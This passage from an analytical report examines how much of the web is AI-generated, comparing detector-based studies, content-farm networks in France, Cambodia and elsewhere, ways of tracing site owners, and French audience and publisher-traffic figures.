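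The scores of human and generated pages overlap, so one page's score is weak evidence of its origin. The system takes fifteen pages from a site and records nine percentiles of their scores, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers trained a simple classifier on sites of known origin to decide from those nine numbers whether a site is mostly generated. If one source wrote most of a site, the detector is right more often than wrong.

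The human examples were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014. For the machine examples, the researchers had language models write new main text for the pages of 1,172 of these sites, keeping the layout and menus. When the classifier used one page per site, it missed 15.2% of the generated sites. With fifteen pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites, which would be about one false alarm among the thousand sites above. One false alarm was a site that hosts the Bible, which is highly predictable to language models because it is so common in their training data. The system rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished human writing.

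He and Govindan ran it on 117,069 English-language sites from crawls between January 2020 and July 2026 and classified 7.3% as mostly generated. Older sites pull that average down. The share was 2.0% among sites whose pages first appeared in the archive in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% among those that first appeared in the first half of 2025. It then dipped and was 20.9% for early 2026, though few sites in the sample were that new.

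The researchers compared pages from before and after the release of ChatGPT on 34,172 sites that had enough of both. They counted a site as having changed if three-quarters of its later pages looked more machine-like than three-quarters of its earlier ones. About 14% of the sites (4,774) met that test, compared with an average of 334 when the researchers shuffled the page dates at random. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. An established site can evidently become something like a content farm without its owner relocating.

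### Newer models and the detectors

The dip in late 2025 may have occurred because the detector, DeGenTWeb, missed more AI-generated sites. In September 2026 the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool for making sites. DeGenTWeb had detected nearly all the Wix sites that the researchers generated in 2025, but it detected none of the 67 they generated after the overhaul. The researchers then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site from GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, 86% of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5, and at most 29% of those from each of MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

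He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds, because looking at fifteen pages doesn't help when all of them score as human. The commercial version of Pangram did much better and correctly judged all 1,320 pages in a small trial. But they estimate that running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. For now, measuring the whole web means using the weaker tool or taking a much smaller sample.

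The two studies also disagree about how well Binoculars works. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found it hardly better than guessing on ordinary web pages. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open version of Pangram flagged. DeGenTWeb gets better results from Binoculars by discarding unsuitable pages and pooling the rest, but its developers built it using sites generated mostly by older models. If newer models wrote much of the recent text, that would explain the small overlap, and DeGenTWeb would be missing many sites. The overlap would also be small if Pangram were wrongly flagging many human-written pages. The Wix trial makes the first explanation more likely but does not rule out the second.

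Even a good detector is unreliable on a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A regulator who wanted to fine the Bulletin's owner over an unlabelled article would have the same problem, and would also have to show that nobody had checked the article, which a detector cannot establish.

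### All pages, new pages and articles

Other estimates range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers counted different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, while the larger study estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

Part of the gap comes from short pages, which the larger study left out. Its researchers calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted pages of every length, which is closer to 10% but still above it. The Pew figure is also a raw share of flagged pages, not adjusted for generated pages that the detector missed. According to the methodology notes to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the team chose its cut-off score to match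 the results of a commercial Pangram model. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, but much of that agreement is expected because most pages are human-written and any two detectors that flag few pages will agree on those.

In the same sample, the share is much higher among recent pages. Of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI authorship in the July 2026 crawl. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not typical of the web. Many are probably news stories and blog posts. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

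The highest estimate is in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency that works on search traffic. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl and averaged the results. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached about 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. In Graphite's own tests, the detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. The sample excludes product pages, home pages and other pages that aren't articles. The study also classifies every article as either human or generated, although many are a mixture, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) noted in reporting the figures.

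| Study | What the researchers counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any length and age | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | English sites new to the archive, mostly generated | Early 2026 | 20.9% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
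| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite's plateau seems at odds with the accelerating growth in the larger study. As new pages gradually outnumber old ones, the share of generated text among all pages can keep rising after the share among new articles levels off, but this would not make it rise nearly twice as fast as before. Either sites are publishing more pages than they used to, or generated text is spreading to kinds of page that Graphite leaves out. The second explanation fits He and Govindan's classification of about 10,000 mostly generated sites by purpose. The largest group, 3,578 sites, belonged to businesses selling services, such as plumbers and heating contractors.

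Bestvater and colleagues checked the general trend without a detector by counting how often pages published since ChatGPT's release used words and constructions that language models favour. Between 2023 and 2026, words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled in frequency, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up these habits.

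### In search results and AI answers

A page in an archive may have no readers, so He and Govindan also looked at what a search engine shows. Between February and August 2025, they sent Bing 10,000 queries, each the title of a random article from the how-to site wikiHow, and collected the top twenty results for each. At least one of the first ten results led to a mostly AI-generated site for 43.8% of the queries, and at least one of the first twenty did for 63.5%.

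The generated sites that the researchers found made up about 7.5% of the results, rather than nearly half. There were 2,470 such sites, and each appeared 6.1 times on average, for a total of about 15,000 appearances among roughly 200,000 results. The true share may well be higher, because the researchers could gather enough suitable pages to classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results.

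Generated sites in the results had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the rest, and appeared about as often. He and Govindan conclude that Bing does not seem to push them down much. However, the comparison covers only sites that reached the top twenty. If Bing had left most content farms out of its index, or had ranked them on the tenth page, the remaining ones could still have had ordinary ranks.

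Graphite reports from a separate study that articles written mostly by AI largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT, and suggests that this is why their share stopped growing. Google may filter more strictly than Bing. How-to questions may also be unusually easy for content farms to target, because plausible general advice answers many of them. Graphite sells search advice, so it has a commercial interest in the question, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Neither result covers searches for local news, where the Bulletin would be competing.

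Chatbots may cite AI-generated pages in their answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary user interfaces. Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct sources cited in the answers as AI-generated. All four services cited such sources, and the share was highest for questions about the environment. The services cited a few domains repeatedly and many others only rarely.

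The questions on politics and health came from a collection that people around the world had typed into AI search tools in spring 2025. Allaham and Diakopoulos kept only the 432 of 1,325 that were relevant to the United States, partly because they did not claim the expertise to judge sources about other countries. Their audit therefore covers readers in the country with the laxest rules on labelling text. A French reader asking about French politics might get better or worse sources. They also point out that generated text is not necessarily poor, so the 16% measures how the sources were written, not how many were wrong.

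### Old domains, shared accounts and paid links

About two-thirds of the generated sites in the Bing results (1,669 of 2,470) had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had been ordinary sites that switched to generated text and then published much faster, judging by how many new pages the archive captured. On one of them, the car-maintenance guides began with a leftover formatting marker that chatbots put around computer code.

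Nearly a fifth of the 1,669 sites had almost nothing in the archive from before ChatGPT and appeared to have been unused, against 1.6% of comparable human-written sites. Another 13.7% had earlier pages but none from 2020 to 2022. CGS.org belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit organisation, in 1997 and later carried blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Old domains are probably attractive because their existing links and history may help them in search. Reusing one also makes it harder to work out who runs a site, because the name, the links and the oldest pages may all come from a previous owner in another country.

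He and Govindan identified sites with the same owner by looking for shared advertising accounts. Each site in Google's AdSense advertising programme includes the ID of the account that receives the money, so two sites with the same ID have the same payee. Of the AI-generated sites that used AdSense, 17.3% shared an ID with another site, about twice the rate for human-written sites. Eighteen sites about food, home and lifestyle shared one ID, and each credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

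Together those eighteen sites held more than 290,000 posts. Writing them would have cost about $2,900 at one cent a page, the invented price used earlier for a machine-written article, and $8.7 million at $30 a page. Given those costs, we would expect this kind of operator. Generated sites in general seem to rely on passing visitors, since only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites.

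A second group of 32 sites carried no advertisements or affiliate links, so it had no visible income. The sites looked identical, ran on the same source code and published short general posts on subjects such as jewellery or science. All of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links that raise their search rankings. The posts seem to exist mainly to make these links look natural, which makes the group a clear case of search engine optimisation (SEO) spam, pages built to influence search rankings. Losing an advertising account would not hurt the operator, but a search engine could defeat the sites' purpose by ignoring their links.

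### Hosts and countries

Neither of the two large studies reports where the sites' servers are or where their owners live. The SAPE links show where one group's customers bought their links, but the owner of the 32 sites could be anywhere. Many generated business sites used the country domains of the United Arab Emirates (.ae), Pakistan (.pk) or the Philippines (.ph). He and Govindan describe these as businesses catering to emerging markets, so their customers are probably local.

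English's lead is what one would expect if operators in poorer countries were writing for richer readers, but it is weak evidence of a legal motive. Many of those readers are American, and operators who write for Americans have almost no labelling rules to escape. Generated English also comes from inside the United States. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly at small local papers.

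The timing is also evidence against a legal motive. The last crawl in either study is from August 2026, the month the EU's labelling duty for text began. Some operators may have moved early, since the law had been expected for years, but nearly all the growth came before anyone in Europe had to label a machine-written article. The August crawl is more useful as a baseline. If generated news sites for European readers change hosts or domains in the following months while similar sites for Americans do not, the difference would be hard to explain by cost alone.

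Testing that would require looking up the server address behind each site's domain name, identifying the company that runs the server, and doing the same for comparable human-written sites. In 2021, Han and colleagues compared misinformation and hate sites with mainstream ones in this way. They estimated that sites behind Cloudflare had about 1.75 times the odds of being misinformation or hate sites, compared with an earlier estimate of 1.03 times for foreign hosting in general.

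That result predates the spread of language models, and many misinformation sites are not content farms. He and Govindan already used software that recognises Cloudflare and other components of a site, and they plan to release their data, so a similar comparison for generated sites should be possible, though it would show only which companies deliver the pages. The advertising accounts are more closely tied to the owners. Google has to know whom it is paying for the eighteen food and lifestyle sites, but outsiders can see only that the sites share an account number.

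## Investigations of particular site networks

Journalists and research groups try to identify the owner and country behind groups of sites, like the eighteen that share an advertising account, by combining small public traces until only one owner fits. They can often link a group of sites to one owner, but it is harder to find out where the owner lives, where the company is based and why it is there, which are the facts needed to show regulatory arbitrage.

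### Tracing an owner

Every domain name has a public record, long known as WHOIS, which gives the registrar, the registration date and sometimes the buyer's name and address. Since the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, registrars have hidden most private buyers' details. Any address that does appear is usually whatever the buyer entered, and the buyer may be a web agency acting for a client. The registration date is more reliable because the registry sets it. If one person buys forty names in a week, the dates link them loosely even when the buyer's name is hidden, but unrelated people will have bought names that week too.

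An advertising account is harder to fake, because the operator needs it to receive the revenue. An AdSense ID appears in the site's code and usually also in ads.txt, a public file that lists the companies allowed to sell the site's ad space. Each line marks an account as direct, meaning that the site's owner controls it, or as a reseller's. Hundreds of unrelated sites can list the same reseller, so an investigator who overlooks the distinction will mistake them for a single network. A direct ID can also mislead if someone copies a competitor's page with the ID still in it. Google publishes the names of account holders who agree to it, but the others can stay confidential.

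Identical code often means a common owner, as it probably did for the 32 sites that linked to customers of the SAPE network. But thousands of unrelated people use the same themes for WordPress, the most common software for running a website. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, reports that early operators in France sold YouTube tutorials on getting machine-written articles into Google Discover, the feed of suggested stories in Google's app and on Android phones, so French sites may also look alike because their owners watched the same tutorial.

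Facebook shows the countries where the administrators of some pages are located. This is one of the few clues to where people are, rather than where their paperwork is filed. However, the administrators may work for an employer in another country, and anyone can disguise their location by routing their connection through a server abroad.

Company registers name a company's directors and registered office. An investigator in France can often find the company behind a site in the register within minutes, provided the operator has posted the legal notice that French law requires. The registered office need not be where the operator works. Estonia, for instance, lets foreigners open a company online, so an operator in Lyon can set up an Estonian company from home.

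Clues that two sites have the same owner are much stronger in combination if they are independent. In an invented example, 300 operators each run the same number of sites, so two sites picked at random have the same owner about once in 300 times. Sites with a common owner share a theme 60% of the time and a registrar 70% of the time, against 10% and 20% for unrelated sites. Finding both matches multiplies the odds of a common owner by 6 × 3.5, or 21, which still leaves only about a 7% chance. Half of all pairs with a common owner also have a matching direct advertising ID, against one unrelated pair in 2,000, so finding that match too multiplies the odds by another 1,000 and raises the chance to nearly 99%. If a popular tutorial recommended both the theme and the registrar, however, those two clues would not be independent, and together they would multiply the odds by much less than 21.

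### The French sites on Next's list

In early 2024 Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French news site Next, began receiving Google alerts for news sites he had never heard of, and found that their journalists did not exist. His list of such sites had about 75 entries by that May and 1,000 by February 2025, when Next published its first articles on them, as Jordaan reported in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (2026). The list held more than 4,000 sites in July 2025 and 8,900 that December. Geste (2026), a trade body for French online publishers, put it at nearly 15,000 in July 2026, and LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) gave about 20,000 in November.

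That is growth of roughly 870 sites a month in the first half of 2026 and 1,250 a month after that, but these are rates of discovery. Manach looks for other domains with the same owner or advertising ID, so tracing one big operator can add hundreds of sites that have been online for years. The domains' registration dates would show how many are new. The definition may also have changed. In December 2025, Krug and Manach's *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* described the sites as generated "en tout ou partie" (wholly or partly), whereas Geste calls them mostly generated.

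Manach does not use detectors, because he thinks they make too many mistakes in both directions. He looks at how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists anywhere else, and who appears in the legal notice. He also counts the owner's other domains and notes formatting habits, such as a list of questions and answers in every article. These checks have an advantage over the software used in the web crawls, because an invented journalist is still invented however good the language model is. But an owner who publishes many articles under one name and often uses lists could fail several of the checks without using a model.

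Outsiders cannot easily measure how often that happens. Manach keeps the full list secret because operators tend to move to new addresses once he exposes them. He showed some of the sites to Waugh's paper, Press Gazette, only under a non-disclosure agreement. Next offers a free browser extension that warns users when they open a listed site, so people can check entries one at a time. Checking 15,000 sites at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Manach has had help from students and from fact-checkers at the newspaper *Libération*, but he has probably added many sites because of who owns them, without reading each one closely.

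The owners are mostly specialists in search engine optimisation. Fewer than 300 of them launched more than 75% of the sites, Manach told Jordaan, and most work alone or run tiny companies. About a hundred manage more than twenty news sites each, and some have more than a hundred "or even more than 10 000". Three-quarters of the 15,000 listed sites is 11,250, an average of at least 37 per operator. But the number varies widely, and if one operator's 10,000 sites are all on the list, they make up two-thirds of it.

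Many of these people are in France. By July 2025 Manach had identified 120 companies and publishers there, including a journalist and media trainer with ten sites. Some of the most prominent sites belong to established groups. In November 2026 Google dropped nine of these prominent sites from Discover, and Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) lists three owned by Reworld Media, a large magazine publisher, and one owned by a group called Pool Presse. The other five belong to SICESI, a subcontractor of the newspapers *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*, and four of those are on the newspapers' own domains. Le Fil IA is a weak source, since it discloses under each summary that software wrote it and nobody read it before publication. But the list summarises an article by Next, and the ownership of well-known magazines is easy to check.

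A publisher that puts generated articles on a national newspaper's domain does so to benefit from the newspaper's standing with Google, not to avoid French law. A company in a tax haven could not provide that standing.

Neither Waugh nor Jordaan mentions an operator who left France, or moved a company out of it, because of law or tax. That is weak evidence that nobody has, since both interviews focus on plagiarism and Google. France's company register could provide better evidence because it records closures and changes of registered office. Anyone with Next's list could count the companies that shut down or moved around August 2026, when the EU's labelling duty began, and look for the same owners abroad.

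Some French operators told Manach that the French market was overcrowded and that they had begun to target other countries. By July 2026 he had found about 1,500 sites in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish, besides the French ones. Geographically, this is the reverse of the Lakeside Bulletin case. An operator in France who publishes for Americans is under the stricter law, because the AI Act applies to operators established in the EU wherever their readers are.

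The exporter also has a better legal reason to leave than an operator with French readers. An operator with French readers who moved outside the EU would still have to label his content, though he would be harder to fine. The exporter would probably have no such duty after moving, unless a court decided that he should have foreseen some European readers. According to Manach, two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site. Even if they earned nothing else that year, the maximum fine for breaking the labelling rule would be about $60,000. With the chances of a fine assumed earlier, 20% at home and 1% abroad, moving would save them $11,400 in expected fines, about twice the assumed cost of the move. If any French operators have moved for legal reasons, these exporters are the most likely to have done so.

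Varactu.fr, the local news site that lost its French press recognition in May, had instead applied to a French commission. Whatever its use of AI, someone trying to escape French regulation is unlikely to have done that. Lafon and colleagues recommend clearer rules for publications that use AI heavily, which would help honest applicants more than they would hinder content farms that never apply.

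*« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, an article by the French media-criticism association Acrimed, quotes the legal notice of another local site, digne-infos.fr. According to the notice, a computer program writes the articles, which go online without prior human review and may contain errors. The site therefore can't use the AI Act's exception for reviewed text. The notice probably doesn't count as a label either, because the Act requires a clear disclosure by the time a reader first sees the text, and hardly anyone opens a legal notice first. Acrimed adds that the far right controls some of France's automated local sites. Those sites may be run more for politics than for advertising revenue.

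### NewsGuard's narrower count

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has a much shorter list that covers more languages. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that it had identified 3,006 AI content farms, more than double the number a year earlier, and that the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. A site has to meet three criteria:

- AI produces a substantial portion of its content, according to Pangram's detector.
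- The site does not clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume that people write the articles.

NewsGuard's analysts then review each site to remove false positives. The second criterion would exclude a content farm with an honest notice at the top of every page, and perhaps digne-infos.fr too, depending on how strictly an analyst read the word "clearly". Next has no such exemption, and it also lists sites that exist mainly to carry links for search engines. These differences help explain why Manach counted 15,000 sites in French while NewsGuard had 3,749 in sixteen languages, including French. Manach has also spent more than two years on one country, which explains part of the gap.

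NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the figure. It licenses the list as a data feed to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, and The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, has integrated it. NewsGuard's announcement includes a quotation from the head of Pangram, which also has a commercial interest. Advertisements do appear on such sites. A farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its Super Bowl sponsorship, though Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the event. The story carried advertisements from companies including Expedia and AT&T.

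The commercial interest probably affects some numbers more than others. NewsGuard has reason to be careful about each site it lists, because advertisers don't want to lose good sites and the owner of a site listed by mistake can complain or sue. But nobody is in a position to complain about the growth rate. The count rose by 743 sites, from 3,006 in March to the 3,749 that Jordaan gave in July. If NewsGuard made the later count in late May, that matches the lowest claimed rate, 300 a month. If the count was current in July, growth was about 190 a month.

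None of the three criteria concerns a site's location, so a content farm in Ohio counts the same as one in Siem Reap. The exception is a group of 358 sites, about 12% of the total in March, that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. These sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe and exist to spread false stories.

### American news from Siem Reap

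*Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia*, published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate on 30 November 2026, describes at least 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that are run from Cambodia and pose as American news outlets. The operators present the pages as small independent newsrooms in Seattle, New York and Washington. They post death hoaxes, celebrity gossip and misleading stories about American politics, and repeatedly target Muslims and immigrants. The posts send readers to the websites, where the operators earn money through AdSense.

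The centre used several of the clues described above:

| Clue | How many could be checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's address in the domain record | 8 of 39 websites | All 8 in Siem Reap province |
| Administrators' locations on Facebook | 119 of about 500 pages | 56 with at least one administrator in Cambodia |
| Usernames on WordPress sites | 29 websites | Mostly names typical of Khmer speakers |
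| Registration date of the domain | 33 domains | All between December 2025 and October 2026 |

All eight sites with a public record had an address in Siem Reap, but eight is too few to show that all 39 did. If the eight were a random sample, a result like this would turn up about 5% of the time even if only 69% of the 39 sites had an address there. The sample is also biased, because it includes only sites whose buyer left the record public. An owner in another country who took more care would be among the other 31.

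The address is unlikely to be false, since someone pretending to run a newsroom in Seattle has no obvious reason to enter a Cambodian province. The clues also come from separate sources, so it would be strange for them all to agree by accident. The buyer fills in the domain record, Facebook determines where administrators are, and the WordPress usernames come from whoever set up the accounts. Two of the pages also once had names in Khmer, Cambodia's official language.

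The evidence about who is in charge is weaker. Facebook's data show no administrator in Cambodia for the other 63 pages with a known location. Usernames and administrators' locations identify the people who post, but an owner anywhere could hire them. Whoever holds the AdSense account receives the money, and Google could identify that person more reliably than these clues can. The evidence also doesn't show whether a language model wrote the articles. A farm like this can run on copied text, although the creation of 242 of the pages in 2026 is what one would expect if writing cost almost nothing.

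### Brown Brothers Media

The owners of Brown Brothers Media can be identified without WHOIS records. Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown run the company under their own name, and its 2025 press release about buying DMNews, a marketing title, named Justin Brown as editor-in-chief. But the company concealed who wrote its articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian found that it bought established publications and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Former insiders said that in 2024 it had fired a large share of its writers as it turned to generative AI.

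*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), a follow-up by Harrison Dupré and Christian, reports that the articles appeared under invented authors with false credentials. The company's titles included *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, and their stories often filled the top of the personal page in Google News. The company had stopped publishing by 30 September, less than two weeks after the exposé.

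A publication that is sold keeps its history under the previous owner, as a reused domain does. *Silicon Canals* began as a technology site in Amsterdam. A reader who looked up its history would find a Dutch newsroom and might suppose that Dutch and EU law governed whoever now wrote the articles, but that author's location depends on the buyer.

The buyer's location is unclear. In September 2024 Justin Brown, one of the three brothers, filmed a video in an Australian national park, warning that AI would take writers' jobs. The video does not establish where he lives, where the company is registered or where its remaining staff work. Judging whether this is arbitrage would require all three, along with the dates of any changes. The purchases have an ordinary commercial explanation in any case, since an old title brings its standing with Google and generated articles cost less than the writers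 who earned that standing.

### Applying the four conditions

The table lists what investigators have established in each case. It leaves out hosts, which are weak evidence of motive and not among the signs Manach looks for.

| Case | Operator | Company | Advertising payee | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites on Next's list | Mostly individuals and tiny firms, many in France | 120 companies and publishers in France by July 2025 | Site owners, often through AdSense | Mainly French |
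| Varactu.fr | A publisher that sought French recognition | Unclear | Unclear | Local, in France |
| Cambodia network | People in Cambodia, at least in part | Unclear | AdSense account, holder unknown | American |
| Brown Brothers Media | Three named brothers | Brown Brothers Media, seat unclear | Presumably the company | Readers of English, many through Google News |
| Storm-1516 sites | Pro-Russian influence operation | Unclear | Beside the point, since the aim is propaganda | American and European |

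A French farm with French readers does not meet the condition of legal difference, because its operator and readers live under the same law. Its owner benefits from concealment. He uses false bylines, changes addresses after exposure and relies on the fact that French investigators can seldom identify anyone for an ordinary press offence. Varactu.fr does not meet that condition either. Some of the exporters might meet it by moving out of the EU, but there is no evidence yet that any has done so.

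The Cambodian operators also fail on difference, but because their readers live in the permissive country. American law protects most of the hostile material about Muslims and immigrants and requires no label on machine-written text, so the operators could have published nearly all of it from a real office in Seattle. Distance helps them with the rest, because anyone they defamed would have to find them and sue across the Pacific. A politician suing in an American court would also have to prove that they knew the story was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Cambodia's clearer advantage is its low cost of living, which, combined with American advertising rates, makes a site profitable with a readership too small to support an office in Seattle.

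Storm-1516 comes closest to regulatory arbitrage. Its sites reach Europeans, European law is stricter than Russian law about pro-Russian disinformation, and no European police force can expect help from Moscow. The case is weaker on motive, because people who work for a pro-Russian operation have a political reason to side with Russia, and Russia's refusal to cooperate is more a benefit of that allegiance than a reason to operate there. To show arbitrage, an investigator would need to find someone who began elsewhere and moved to Russia, or set up a company there, in order to publish. NewsGuard's count of 358 sites is not evidence of such a move.

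For Brown Brothers Media, the first and second conditions both depend on facts about the company's seat. Reach is certain. Enforcement, in the narrow sense of stopping the articles, came quickly once reporters had named the owners, though not from a government.

In nearly every case, the timing is evidence against a legal motive. Next had listed almost 15,000 sites before the EU's labelling duty began, and Brown Brothers Media cut its writers two years before that. Only the Cambodian network developed around the time the duty began, and the duty did not apply to it because its readers were American.

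## Audience figures and costs to publishers and volunteers

France has the best figures on how many people visit generated news sites, because Manach's list for Next gave the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie a set of sites to measure. In April 2026, 232 of the listed sites drew 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of people in France, up from 15.7 million in October 2025, according to GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). GESTE, whose members are publishers that compete with these sites, runs the study with Next and Médiamétrie, but Médiamétrie, which also measures French television audiences, does the counting.

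### How the panel counts visitors

Médiamétrie has a panel of about 20,000 people and automatically records every site they open on a computer, phone or tablet. It weights the results to match the population and combines them with traffic counts from the sites themselves. A monthly visitor is anyone who opened at least one of the listed sites that month, so someone who opened a site once by accident counts the same as a daily reader.

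Each panellist represents roughly 3,200 people, which is precise enough for estimating a total in the millions. But a site with 50,000 visitors a month would have about 16 panellists among its visitors, and chance alone could move its estimate by half in either direction. In the first study, Krug and Manach found that 87% of the sites visited had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while six had more than two million. The largest publisher reached 7.3 million people, nearly half of the total audience.

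The rise from 15.7 to 23 million comes mostly from a change in the list of sites counted. The first study used sites that had appeared among Google Discover's 1,000 most recommended. The second added sites recommended by MSN, Microsoft's news portal. Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information générés par* (2026) gives the April 2025 figure for the newer list, which allows a fair comparison.

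| Month | Site list | Monthly visitors |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First study | 14.8 million |
| October 2025 | First study | 15.7 million |
| April 2025 | Second study | 21.9 million |
| April 2026 | Second study | 23 million |

On the newer list, the audience grew by 5% in a year. The two lists' figures for the same month differ by 7.1 million, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent rise.

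The percentages aren't quite comparable either. The first study's percentage is a share of everyone aged two and over, about 64 million people. The second, 39.1%, implies a base of about 59 million, which matches the population aged 11 and over used in Médiamétrie's *Audience Internet Global* (2026). On the first study's base, 23 million visitors would be about 36%.

### Short visits, older readers

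In October 2025, a person who opened any of the generated sites on a given day spent 75 seconds on them, compared with 11 minutes and 14 seconds for a visitor to ordinary news sites. The visitor to generated sites opened about three pages, compared with about ten for the news-site visitor. Multiplying time by visitors gives around 36,000 hours a day on the generated sites and 3.2 million on news sites, a ratio of about 1 to 90. For scale, people in France aged 11 and over spent an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes a day online in April 2026.

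The daily audience was 3.5 million in April 2026, so the average monthly visitor came on between four and five days that month. In October 2025, on the older list, the average was between three and four days.

People aged 50 and over made up 74% of daily visitors in October 2025, compared with 64% for news sites and 46% for the internet as a whole. Only 3% were between 15 and 24. Slightly more than half of visitors were economically inactive, which at these ages mostly means retired. The older audience may reflect where the links appear as much as any weakness in older readers' judgement, since Discover shows stories to people who have not searched for anything.

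In April 2026, more than 60% of the traffic came from Google and 17% from Meta, the owner of Facebook, compared with 77% and 10% in October 2025. Médiamétrie bases these shares on the site a panellist had open immediately before, whether or not the person clicked a link there. Google's share is high partly because the researchers looked for sites that Google recommends. The Cambodian pages rely partly on Facebook, and a farm that relied on it alone could have a large French audience and not appear on the list.

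Visit counts do not show whether readers believed a story, noticed that a machine had written it or acted on it. Someone who spent half a minute on a page could have read two paragraphs of false health advice, or seen at once that the page was junk and left. To measure belief, researchers would have to question the panellists, ideally after showing some of them a false story and others a true one. Harm is even harder to measure from visits, because a recipe and a false report of a politician's death each count as one page.

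On the day they opened a generated site, 84% of these visitors also opened an ordinary news site, compared with 36% of all internet users. These visitors are heavy internet users in general, so the difference doesn't show that generated articles stimulate an interest in news. But the 84% figure suggests that generated sites have not replaced newspapers for most of their readers.

### What publishers have lost

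GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l'IA* (2025) describes AI-generated sites as parasites on media that employ journalists, but does not estimate how much those media lose. French publishers have lost readers. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, tracked seven French and six British general news sites from July 2025 to September 2026. The median French title had 22.1% fewer visits in September 2026 than a year earlier. Visits fell by 49.9% at *Libération* and 15.7% at *20 Minutes*.

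The panel data give a rough upper limit on how much generated sites could have contributed to the fall. In October 2025 they had 4.4 million page views a day, against 171 million on news sites. If all of those views would otherwise have gone to newspapers, an assumption generous to the publishers' case, news sites would have had 2.5% more page views. At the invented advertising rate used earlier, $2 per thousand views, they would have earned another $3.2 million a year between them. Doubling both figures to allow for the wider list still leaves most of a 22% fall unexplained.

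That ceiling is an average, and some publishers may have lost much more. A farm might rewrite a small investigative outlet's only big story of the month within the hour and take its place in Discover. To measure this, a researcher could compare visits to stories that farms rewrote with visits to similar stories that they left alone. But farms pick stories that are already doing well, so the copied stories might still get more visits than the others even if copying reduced their traffic.

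Smyrnaios was investigating a different possible cause, Google's AI Overviews, which launched in French on 22 July 2026 along with AI Mode, a similar feature. If they had caused the French losses, French sites should have fallen behind British ones after July, because Britain got AI Overviews earlier. Over the year, though, the British sites lost slightly more, 26.6%. The French fall also began in April, just after a Google ranking update in which 239 French domains lost positions and 17 gained them.

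Smyrnaios then examined 161 queries that bring readers to three large French sites. By September, queries that showed an overview accounted for 19% of clicks, up from 0.3% in July. Overviews appeared on 12 of the queries, such as "programme tv" and "pain perdu" (French toast), and none was about current events. *Le Figaro* got 361,000 clicks a month from "programme tv" alone, more than from its ten biggest news queries combined. AI answers therefore threaten the service pages that help pay for reporting, while news traffic is falling for some other reason.

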